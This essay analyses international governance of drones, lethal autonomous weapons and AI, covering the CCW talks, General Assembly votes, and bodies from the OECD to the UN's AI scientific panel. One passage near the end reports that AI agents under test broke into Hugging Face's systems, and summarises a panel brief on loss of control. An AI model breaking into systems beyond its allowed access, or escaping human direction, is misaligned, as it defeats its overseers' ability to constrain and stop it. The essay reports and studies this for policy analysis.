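In a separate dispute over evidence, DJI challenged its place on a Pentagon list of firms that allegedly support the Chinese military. In August 2026 an appeals court found "no publicly stated rationale" for the claim that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, according to *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026). The judges faulted the lower court for relying only on the unclassified record and told it to reconsider. EPIC lost because its members could not prove an injury in public, whereas the evidence against DJI, if the government has any, may be secret.

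The FCC had little history with drones, so it is a poor example of the first institution shaping later governance. Congress and the security agencies turned to it because it could keep a product off the market. But the drone listing has become a model for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), it was the first time the FCC had listed a whole category of foreign products instead of particular companies. The FCC added routers in March 2026, then power inverters and advanced robots in July. Peter Jeydel, a trade lawyer, argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that these decisions put in doubt the future of the Commerce Department office that handles foreign technology risks.

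### Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies have used drones as ammunition in large numbers. Ukraine's government says its factories made more than two million in 2024. Most fly less than 20 kilometres with a few kilograms of explosive, so they fall far below the MTCR's thresholds. Soldiers on both sides also use quadcopters designed for photographers. DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, and in 2023 China restricted exports of some drones and parts. Those decisions, by a company and a government outside the MTCR, affected the supply of small drones more than the regime's guidelines could.

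The regime matters more for Russia's long-range drones, though mainly through its equipment list. Iran supplied Russia with the Shahed, a drone that can fly more than 1,000 kilometres and explodes on its target. Its payload of only about 50 kilograms would put it in Category II. In 2015 the UN Security Council copied the MTCR's list into the resolution that endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran, so transfers of such drones needed the Council's permission until October 2023.

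In 2022 the United States, Britain and France accused Iran and Russia of breaking that resolution. Both denied it, and Russia, an MTCR member with a veto in the Council, opposed a UN investigation. The missile list had given the accusers a binding rule to cite, but it did not stop the deliveries, and Russia soon built the drones itself.

Most of the argument about the MTCR concerns large drones, which have been less important in the war in Ukraine. The United States has withheld its large drones from Ukraine, but according to Kuramitsu this was because it feared Russia would capture the technology. The MTCR probably did make Reapers rarer for about three decades, especially in countries that bought only from the United States. It had little influence over cheaper drones, which have caused most of the deaths in Ukraine.

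Aviation rules have even less to do with the fighting, since Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights on the first day of the invasion. Elsewhere they govern daily use quite closely. A photographer in Ohio who flies at 100 metres and keeps the drone in sight is following FAA rules, which apply regardless of what Congress and the security agencies decide about who may sell new models.

Human rights investigators have had better evidence in Ukraine than Emmerson had in Pakistan. In May 2025 a commission of inquiry that reports to the Human Rights Council found that Russian drone operators had deliberately hunted civilians along the Dnipro river in Kherson province, and called the killings crimes against humanity. The commission interviewed residents and checked hundreds of videos, many of them recorded by the drones' own cameras and posted on pro-Russian channels. It cannot arrest anyone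 or compensate the wounded, but prosecutors can use its evidence.

The Council had created the commission in March 2022, by 32 votes to 2, to investigate all violations in the war. The United States, Britain and France voted in favour. Eight years earlier, all three had voted against a Council resolution on drone strikes like their own.

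## Autonomous weapons between the Human Rights Council and the weapons convention

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of extrajudicial killings, presented a report to the Human Rights Council on future weapons that, once activated, would select and attack targets without further human intervention. His definition closely followed an American defence department directive of November 2012. The armed drones he examined in another report that year were different because pilots on the ground decided when to fire.

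Heyns accepted that autonomous weapons might save soldiers' lives and would never kill out of panic or revenge. He doubted that they could recognise a soldier trying to surrender, or judge whether the likely harm to civilians was excessive for what an attack would gain. He also feared that governments would go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own people, and that after an unlawful killing the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer could each blame the others.

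Better engineering might answer some of these objections, but Heyns's objection from dignity would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Machines "lack morality and mortality", he wrote, and so should not have the power of life and death over people. Sceptics reply that an artillery shell is also incapable of respecting its victims, and that a commander decides to launch an autonomous weapon just as a gunner decides to fire a shell. The two sides disagree about whether a general decision to launch is enough, or whether someone has to consider the particular person who will die.

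Heyns asked the Council to call for national moratoria on testing, making, transferring and using these weapons until governments had agreed on rules. He also wanted a panel of experts from fields such as law, robotics, military operations and ethics to propose a framework. He hoped governments would act before armies came to depend on the weapons, which was also Collingridge's argument for early control. In the debate, Pakistan asked for a ban, while Britain opposed even a moratorium and said that existing law was enough. The Council did not call for moratoria or set up the panel. It was the first UN body to discuss autonomous weapons in depth, but it did not become their first institutional home because it gave nobody a continuing mandate to deal with them.

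### The French proposal

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which governments adopted in 1980, is a framework for negotiating protocols against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. This task makes it a security body, although its rules belong to the law of war. In November 2013 the French ambassador who chaired its annual meeting proposed taking up autonomous weapons, and the members agreed to hold four days of informal talks on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" the following May.

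France, the United States and Britain all preferred the CCW. Officials said one reason was that its meetings bring together diplomats, military officers and experts in the law of war. The CCW also works by consensus, whereas the Human Rights Council decides by majority and outvoted all three countries on drones four months later. Whether or not this influenced their choice, governments investing in military robots had a good deal to gain from being able to veto decisions.

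Campaigners for a ban also welcomed the move. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition formed in April 2013, knew that the CCW had banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies used them widely. The CCW could also produce a binding protocol, while the Human Rights Council could only pass recommendations. The case fits the selection effect poorly, because opponents and supporters of a ban chose the same forum for opposite reasons.

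Heyns urged the Council to stay involved, since police forces might also acquire such weapons and the CCW dealt only with war. The Council returned to the subject occasionally. In a 2016 report on how police should handle demonstrations, Heyns and a fellow investigator told it that governments should prohibit autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. In 2022 the Council asked its advisory committee to study new military technologies. By then arms-control diplomats firmly controlled the negotiations.

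### Twelve years of talks

The CCW's parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, their five-yearly review conference then created a Group of Governmental Experts open to all parties. The group first met in November 2017. Two years later the parties endorsed its 11 guiding principles, which affirm that the law of war applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for what the weapons do. Under the principles, governments should also review the legality of new weapons and guard against theft by terrorists.

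The principles prohibited nothing. One of them describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject, so the delegates wrote their own forum's claim to the subject into the principles. In September 2026 India was still saying that later rules should build on them. This is Pierson's coordination effect again, although India also has its own reason to prefer a non-binding text, since it opposes quick negotiations.

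In December 2021 many parties wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but others, including the United States, Russia and India, resisted, and the group went on talking. In November 2023 the parties asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft, which delegates called the rolling text, and revised it as the talks went on. Over three years the delegates spent 30 days in formal meetings on it.

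The chairman's text gave the talks some momentum that the CCW as a whole lacked. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that the parties' annual meeting in November 2025 shrank from three days to one and lasted 31 minutes.

Campaigners, lawyers and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) could attend the expert group and speak, so outsiders had much easier access than they have to the UN's new cyber body. About a third of the UN's members, including Indonesia and Egypt, are not parties to the CCW. A few of the governments that are parties do most of the talking. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 49 countries that spoke at the March 2026 session, for themselves or for a group. Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil each spoke at least ten times.

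The experts discussed categories of weapon far more than actual attacks. The best-known report of an autonomous attack came from investigators working for the UN Security Council, who wrote in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The investigators did not establish whether the drones had selected human targets without an operator, and the manufacturer denied that the drones could do so. The CCW has nobody who could examine the drones or question the soldiers. The rolling text of December 2025 left investigation to each government's internal procedures.

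### What consensus removed

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its report by consensus. For the first time, governments including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel had agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. They described it as a combination of weapons and other components, working together, that can find a target, then select and engage it, with no human operator having to step in.

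In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari examines the wording. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". This would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. Sari thinks the looser new phrase, "operating together", could cover parts of a large network of sensors and computers merely because they can help select a target. Governments might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon.

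The definition also specifies engagement "in a way that results in loss of life". Heyns, whose post dealt with killings, had called his subject lethal autonomous robotics. The word "lethal" fits the CCW less well, because the convention covers any weapon that causes needless injury, and its laser protocol bans a weapon that blinds. The Red Cross usually leaves the word out. The December 2025 rolling text from the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, included a clause meant to limit the word's effect, under which a system still counted if a user could merely damage objects or injure people with it. When the delegates adopted the final wording, In den Bosch read out an interpretation of it, and Colombia and Ireland want later talks to respect that interpretation.

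This is some evidence that a forum's vocabulary can stay in use after the subject moves to another forum. It is weaker evidence than the Budapest wording in the cybercrime treaty, because governments with advanced weapons have their own reasons for keeping the definition narrow. The core phrase about selecting and engaging targets came from the Pentagon before either UN forum took up the subject.

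The consensus rule had its clearest effect on a paragraph about manufacturing, stockpiling and transferring illegal systems. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the session on 3 September, records In den Bosch's explanation of why he cut the whole paragraph. Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. He suggested that negotiators might return to the paragraph later.

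He settled another dispute by copying the preamble of the 1980 convention, which every government in the room had already accepted. Old language is easier to agree on when anyone can refuse new language, so the text moved towards restating existing law. Some delegations also objected to a paragraph on how well people must be able to understand these systems, because its terms had no agreed meaning in the law of war.

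Much of that paragraph was removed within the week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a similar transcript of a preparatory meeting held a few days later, records governments' regrets about what was lost. Brazil regretted the removal of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and of the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement for human approval before a system's mission or targets change significantly, and Ireland and Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

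The American delegate praised the report and named the definition and the passages on human judgement as its main advances. Russia also welcomed it, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the text fell short of the progress the group had made, but was enough to start negotiations. That seems fair. The report keeps a structure that treaty supporters wanted, banning some systems and regulating the rest, and it requires control and human judgement. But it lacks most of the detail an engineer or a commander would need to know what to do differently.

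### Dignity, policing and borders

Under the law of war, a weapon must be able to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. Better sensors can help meet both requirements. Russia's argument at the September meeting that autonomous weapons have great advantages in reducing harm was reasonable by these standards. But it does not answer Heyns's objection to letting a machine decide, which would hold even if the machine made fewer errors than a soldier.

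The rolling text of December 2025 did not mention dignity or human rights law. One sentence, about the chain of command, required states to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations", but that wording had been removed by the following September. The moral argument is still common outside the negotiations. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross warned in a joint appeal in August 2026 that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line".

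The Red Cross wanted rules that would have served both the human rights and the weapons-law frames. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also proposed limiting the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Other objects may be military targets only briefly, such as a bus that carries troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. Earlier versions of the rolling text included this limit, but the final report contains neither proposal.

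Police and border forces fall outside the talks because the CCW's members excluded riots and other violence short of armed conflict when they extended the convention to civil wars in 2001. Yet a weapon that an army buys for the battlefield can easily pass to a border guard. The Red Cross paper warned of this and noted that police may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A machine that fires when someone approaches a fence could hardly meet that standard.

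Decisions about police robots have therefore been left to whichever authority is in charge. In 2022 San Francisco's elected supervisors approved a policy allowing police to kill with remotely controlled robots in extreme cases, then reversed it a week later after protests. Those robots had human operators, so even a strong CCW protocol would probably not have covered them, in peace or war. But the episode suggests that local authorities may also set the rules for autonomous police robots when they arrive.

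The choice of forum probably caused this gap, because the exclusion was in the CCW's text before the debate began. The Human Rights Council could have discussed use by soldiers, police and border guards together, but it could not have bound any of them, and it had already failed to act on the moratoria.

### Lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

The CCW's record gives some idea of what its members can agree on. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Sweden and the Red Cross had campaigned for a ban for years, and the American defence department, after long resistance, gave up such weapons shortly before the final talks. Few armies had these lasers, their military value was small, and generals could imagine their own soldiers being blinded. The protocol also let armies keep lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs.

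Autonomous weapons have almost none of these features. Large armies expect them to matter, particularly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Both sides in that war have fitted drones with software that can follow a target after jamming cuts the radio link. Blinding lasers are also easier to define, because the definition can rest on the injury they cause. A drone that picks its own target may look the same as one that waits for an order, and a software update can turn one into the other.

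The main powers saw more value in landmines, so in May 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened its rules on mines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited willing governments to write a ban outside the CCW, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The treaty's parties later destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. It may still have affected American conduct, since the only known American use of anti-personnel mines between 1991 and 2022 was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. But American forces also fought few wars in that period where mines would have helped them much.

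Governments went outside the CCW for a second time over cluster munitions, weapons that scatter small bombs, many of which don't explode until someone picks them up. After the CCW's 2006 review conference refused to negotiate a ban, Norway brought together willing states, and 94 governments signed a treaty banning the weapons in Oslo in December 2008. The United States then backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have let countries keep newer models. In November 2011 about 50 governments refused it because it would have given legal cover to weapons they had just banned. The CCW's consensus rule can therefore also block a text that the strongest military powers want.

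Recent withdrawals have made both treaties weaker examples. Lithuania left the cluster-munition treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which had never accepted either treaty, and said they needed every means of defending themselves. Ukraine declared in 2025 that it was suspending the mine ban, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country at war leave until the war ends. More than 150 countries remain in the mine treaty, but such a treaty evidently weakens when a dangerous neighbour that has not joined it attacks.

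### Votes in New York

From 2023, Austria and its allies used the UN General Assembly to put pressure on the CCW, and at times seemed to be preparing an alternative to it. Every UN member can vote in the Assembly, and none has a veto. The table shows the votes in the First Committee. The full Assembly votes again later in the year, with slightly different totals.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against | Main request |
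|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | A report from the Secretary-General on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Consultations in New York, open to all UN members |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Completion of the CCW's draft elements, with a view to negotiations |
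| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Negotiations on an instrument in the CCW |

The consultations took place over two days in May 2025. Countries outside the CCW could take part, and delegates could discuss human rights, ethics and policing without those subjects being ruled out of scope. If the Assembly had turned these meetings into a standing negotiation, it would have become a second forum for the issue, with a broader scope than the CCW. Instead, the next two resolutions directed governments back to the CCW, and the Assembly has so far done more to press for negotiations than to host them.

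The majority could have started treaty negotiations in the General Assembly, as Russia did on cybercrime in 2019 with only 79 votes. But many governments that supported the 2026 resolution do not want a separate treaty process. At the September meeting South Africa, a firm supporter of a binding treaty, warned against moving the subject out of the CCW because competing forums would deepen divisions. South Korea, Japan and India also wanted the talks to stay in the CCW. The 163 votes are therefore strong evidence of support for negotiations, but not of willingness to hold them without the United States and Russia.

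The United States changed its vote between 2024 and 2025, after a change of president, while the forum and its rules stayed the same. As in the cyber talks twenty years earlier, American interests explain the shift better than the institution does.

### The November mandate

The CCW's parties had to decide at their review conference, from 16 to 20 November 2026, what would follow the expert group's report. By early September, according to Automated Decision Research, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Seven governments, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower plan from the Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, with 15 days in each of two years and a draft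 protocol by 2028.

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to JURIST, the count included states that were merely open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law was adequate. Under the consensus rule, their opposition was enough to stop a treaty mandate.

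Delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. They asked the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The main opponents could not accept the word "protocol", which Schialer's plan had contained. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The mandate goes further than the 2023 one, since the group can now write an instrument and not just its elements. But after 13 years on the subject, governments had still not settled whether the instrument would be binding.

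France, which had brought the subject to the CCW, had told the September meeting that it would accept a mandate to negotiate, but would also work for one acceptable to all. It got less than it was ready for because the forum gave others a veto. France did not press the point very hard, so this is modest evidence that the institution affected the result. The United States came closer to what it wanted. Its delegate had asked in September for a mandate of several years, with more meetings and no rush.

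Singapore argued for patience at the same meeting. Its delegate said that a binding treaty would be the gold standard, but that one without the states with the most advanced weapons could hardly be effective. Talks that include those states can at least influence how their military lawyers interpret existing law. The United States also proposed that governments exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons, which would be useful if they did it honestly. The withdrawals from the mine treaty support Singapore's argument, as does the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the General Assembly launched by majority vote and which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

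Supporters of a faster process answer that the talks have become a way of avoiding rules. The CCW last adopted a protocol in 2003. Panama's delegate doubted that another round of the same discussions would be worth the cost, and suggested cutting the meetings to five days a year if governments would not negotiate. The Red Cross delegate said the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". Governments are also buying the weapons while they talk, so the states with the most to lose from a treaty will probably have even more to lose in 2028.

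I think the landmine comparison helps the treaty's supporters less than they suggest. Many governments that signed in Ottawa had mines to destroy, and the campaign included doctors and survivors from dozens of countries who described what mines do. A treaty on autonomous weapons that left out the United States, Russia and China would mostly bind governments that have few or no such weapons. Compliance would also be hard to check. The treaty might do the most good by influencing exporters and suppliers in the countries that joined, which would matter because many military drones contain parts from several countries.

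Governments could also combine the two approaches. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a UN conference that worked by consensus. A few days later its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Governments that want a protocol on autonomous weapons could do the same with the expert group's text if the group has written a usable one by 2028. Panama has suggested using a clause in the CCW that lets a majority of its parties call a conference on a new protocol, but delegates there would have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the original convention, by consensus.

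If the expert group recommends a binding protocol in 2028, the United States and Russia can block it. Governments that want a treaty can likewise block a recommended voluntary framework, as their predecessors blocked the weaker protocol on cluster munitions in 2011.

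## AI in international bodies

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons deal with one use of AI. In other forums, and for other reasons, governments took up AI as a general technology used by banks, hospitals and offices as well as armies.

On a strict reading of the definition, the first institution to take up AI was a standards committee. In 2017 the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publish voluntary technical standards, set up a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42. Its members are national standards institutes, and it writes terminology and management standards rather than public policy. The first organisation in which governments took on a continuing task was the OECD, a Paris-based group of 38 mostly rich democracies that studies economic policy and advises its members on it. Its digital policy committee agreed in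 May 2018 to form an expert group, and ministers adopted the resulting principles a year later. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) instructs the committee to continue its work on AI, give governments a place to exchange information and report back periodically.

The OECD is closer to a trade body than to a security or rights body, although it doesn't settle trade disputes. Its recommendation treats public trust as a condition for adopting AI, and aims to make trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". Its five principles for AI developers and users also cover human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups prepared the principles in four meetings. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon,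 Maas and Kemp noted that leading AI firms were represented in this group but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority.

The OECD's AI principles are not legally binding. The OECD (2024) reviewed them after five years, relying mainly on officials' descriptions of their own governments' policies, which were compiled in a database of 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions. The review took the number of initiatives as a sign of commitment, but that number is weak evidence of whether the policies protected anyone.

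In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its AI principles, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia and India, welcomed principles drawn from them. Canada and France had proposed an International Panel on AI. According to Cihon and colleagues, the United States vetoed it at the G7, the group of rich democracies, and negotiations moved to the OECD. The negotiations led to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The United States joined in 2020, and its officials presented the partnership as a counterweight to China. In March 2024, the partnership's council could have set up a secretariat outside the OECD but chose to merge with it (GPAI, 2024).

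This looks like the coordination effect that Pierson describes, since the OECD already had the staff, the data and the principles. But the United States had blocked the more independent panel at the start, so American preferences explain the choice of the OECD about as well.

### One definition in many laws

The OECD's most widely copied product is its definition of an "AI system". The 2019 version described a machine-based system that made predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". Congress copied most of that wording into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Chatbots then made the definition look dated, because they write whole documents and pursue some objectives that nobody has spelled out.

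The OECD's revised definition of November 2023 covers any machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The Council of Europe's AI treaty repeats this almost word for word, the EU's AI Act rearranges the same phrases, and California adopted a close variant in 2024. The US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 still uses the OECD's earlier wording.

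The OECD's definition meets the vocabulary test less fully than this list suggests. The OECD changed its text within about three weeks of its committee's approval, whereas the United States spent years trying to change the missile regime's threshold for drones. Influence also ran both ways. The OECD replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones partly to match other international negotiations, and EU legislators were settling their own text in the same months.

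The definition also commits governments to very little. It covers a spam filter as well as the most capable chatbot, so lawmakers must decide separately in each law which systems are dangerous and what to do about them. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, did not use the definition in its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The recommendation instead describes systems that process data in ways resembling intelligent behaviour, on the grounds that a fixed definition would soon go out of date.

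### A rights treaty with exceptions

UNESCO's recommendation, which its 193 members adopted by consensus, goes further than the OECD's on some subjects. It opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and advises against leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. A group of 24 experts wrote the first draft, and governments then revised it. Members report on their progress every few years, but UNESCO cannot force governments to follow the text. The United States had left UNESCO in 2018 and was not a member when the others adopted the recommendation.

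Only the Council of Europe has produced a binding treaty on AI in general. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. Many of its principles, including transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability, resemble those of the earlier recommendations, as Rabitz predicts when nonbinding rules become binding. The convention also obliges governments to provide a remedy when an AI system violates someone's human rights, to keep enough records for that person to contest a decision, and to consider banning uses incompatible with human rights.

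These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Governments must also address the risks from other companies' use of AI, but may do so through "other appropriate measures" instead of the treaty's own obligations. A woman whose welfare claim is rejected by an agency's software could therefore rely on the treaty's safeguards in any country where the treaty applies. If a private employer's software rejects her job application, her protection depends on which option her government chose.

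Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect international law. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use.

The forum only partly explains these exceptions. The United States took part as a non-voting observer and wanted obligations on private companies to be optional. The EU wanted companies covered, but European governments also wanted to protect their security services. In early 2023 the negotiators moved the drafting to a group that campaign organisations could not attend, reportedly at American request. The Council's members could have outvoted the United States, but they wanted its signature. It signed on the day the treaty opened for signature, though this did not commit it to ratify.

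The Council of Europe's focus on human rights had some effect on the remedies in its AI convention. The OECD recommends that people be able to challenge an AI system's output, while the convention legally requires a comparable safeguard. No international court hears complaints under the convention, but people in the Council's member states can still take a human rights violation to the European Court of Human Rights.

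### Military AI

Because the general texts left out armies, separate forums developed for military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea began the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) conferences in The Hague in February 2023. The conferences cover autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI, such as software that suggests targets, analyses intelligence or plans supplies. Officers, companies, academics and campaigners attend alongside diplomats.

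About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the first call to action. In Seoul in 2024, 61 governments, but not China, endorsed a more detailed text that asked states to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

The talks on autonomous weapons let any one state block a result, which keeps the strongest military powers taking part but weakens the text. REAIM can publish a text that these powers reject, but they do not join it. Neither forum has persuaded them to accept specific limits. The First Committee of the UN General Assembly has also taken up military AI. In 2024 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on it, and a later resolution provided for informal talks in Geneva in 2026.

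### Catastrophic risk at the summits

Under the OECD's principles, AI systems should pose no "unreasonable" safety risk, but the principles do not cover disasters. Heads of government took up that subject in November 2023, when the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited 28 countries and the EU to Bletchley Park. All of them, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Quartz reported that the meeting also produced agreements to vet companies' models before release and to convene an expert panel inspired by the UN's climate panel. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the report that followed. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks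 below those levels.

France renamed the third meeting the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. More of the programme covered jobs, energy, culture and public access to AI, and the final statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About 60 countries and organisations signed the statement, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain wanted more on national security and on how governance would work in practice. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

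Defenders of the change had a reasonable case. Most countries have no company that trains the largest models, so they have more immediate use for cheap computing power and trained engineers than for tests of models built abroad. The fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, took up these interests. More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed its voluntary declaration.

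The summits have no permanent secretariat or mandate, so each host chooses the agenda. The choice of host and the change of American president in January 2025 therefore explain the summits' treatment of catastrophic risk better than anything decided at the first meeting, at Bletchley. Bletchley had a more lasting effect through its scientific report, which continued regardless of what the hosts emphasised.

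### The UN's panel of forty

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel publishes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs when it chooses. Governments, companies and others discuss the report at the Global Dialogue, which lasts up to two days and whose chairs write a summary. Neither body's mandate covers military AI.

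When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States demanded a vote and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. It objected that the panel was a significant overreach of the UN's mandate, according to the UN account of the meeting. An American diplomat said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. China voted for the panel and urged it to focus on helping poorer countries build their own capacity.

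The negotiators of the UN's AI panel departed from the obvious model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, explains that governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers and that a full assessment cycle takes six to seven years. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the AI panel, while rich countries strongly resisted any channel for government influence. The panel therefore works faster and more freely, but its briefs get less scientific review, and governments have less reason to feel bound by its findings. Almost everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet by Oweke's count four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

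The panel's freedom soon affected the agenda. Its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covered seven fields, from economics to child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio, now one of the panel's two chairs, warned that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel also restated Collingridge's dilemma about the timing of control. The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days after the report came out.

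The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first brief to the events of summer 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the panel's summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It identifies three conditions for this, all present that summer: a goal that the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

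The Assembly's resolution does not mention loss of control. It links the Dialogue mainly to development goals and digital inequality, and lists safe and trustworthy AI as one of seven topics. No government had to approve the brief, so none could remove the subject. This is fairly good evidence that the panel's design mattered, although an incident on that scale would have put the issue on some agenda anyway.

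| Body | Who belongs | Outside experts | Main evidence | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 members, plus others that accept its principles | Company staff, unions, academics and campaigners, in expert groups | Governments' reports on their own policies | Review and advice |
| UNESCO | Nearly every country | 24 appointed experts wrote the first draft | Governments' reports and self-assessments | Review and advice |
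| Council of Europe convention | Council members and outside governments that join | Observers in full meetings, but not in the drafting group | Risk assessments, records and complaints from people affected | National remedies, and discussion among the parties |
| AI summits | Governments the host invites | Company heads, researchers, some campaigners | A commissioned scientific report and companies' promises | Public criticism only |
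| UN panel and Dialogue | All UN members may attend the Dialogue | 40 panel members; companies and campaigners at the Dialogue | Published research | Nothing; the panel may not prescribe policy |
| REAIM | Governments that choose to attend | Officers, companies, academics, campaigners | Military experience and expert studies | Public criticism only |

### One central body or many

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues saw this patchwork forming and asked whether governments should replace it with a single institution. A central body would have more authority. The WTO, for example, has enough that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with others that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades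 to correct this. A single institution would also mean fewer meetings for small countries and campaign groups to attend.

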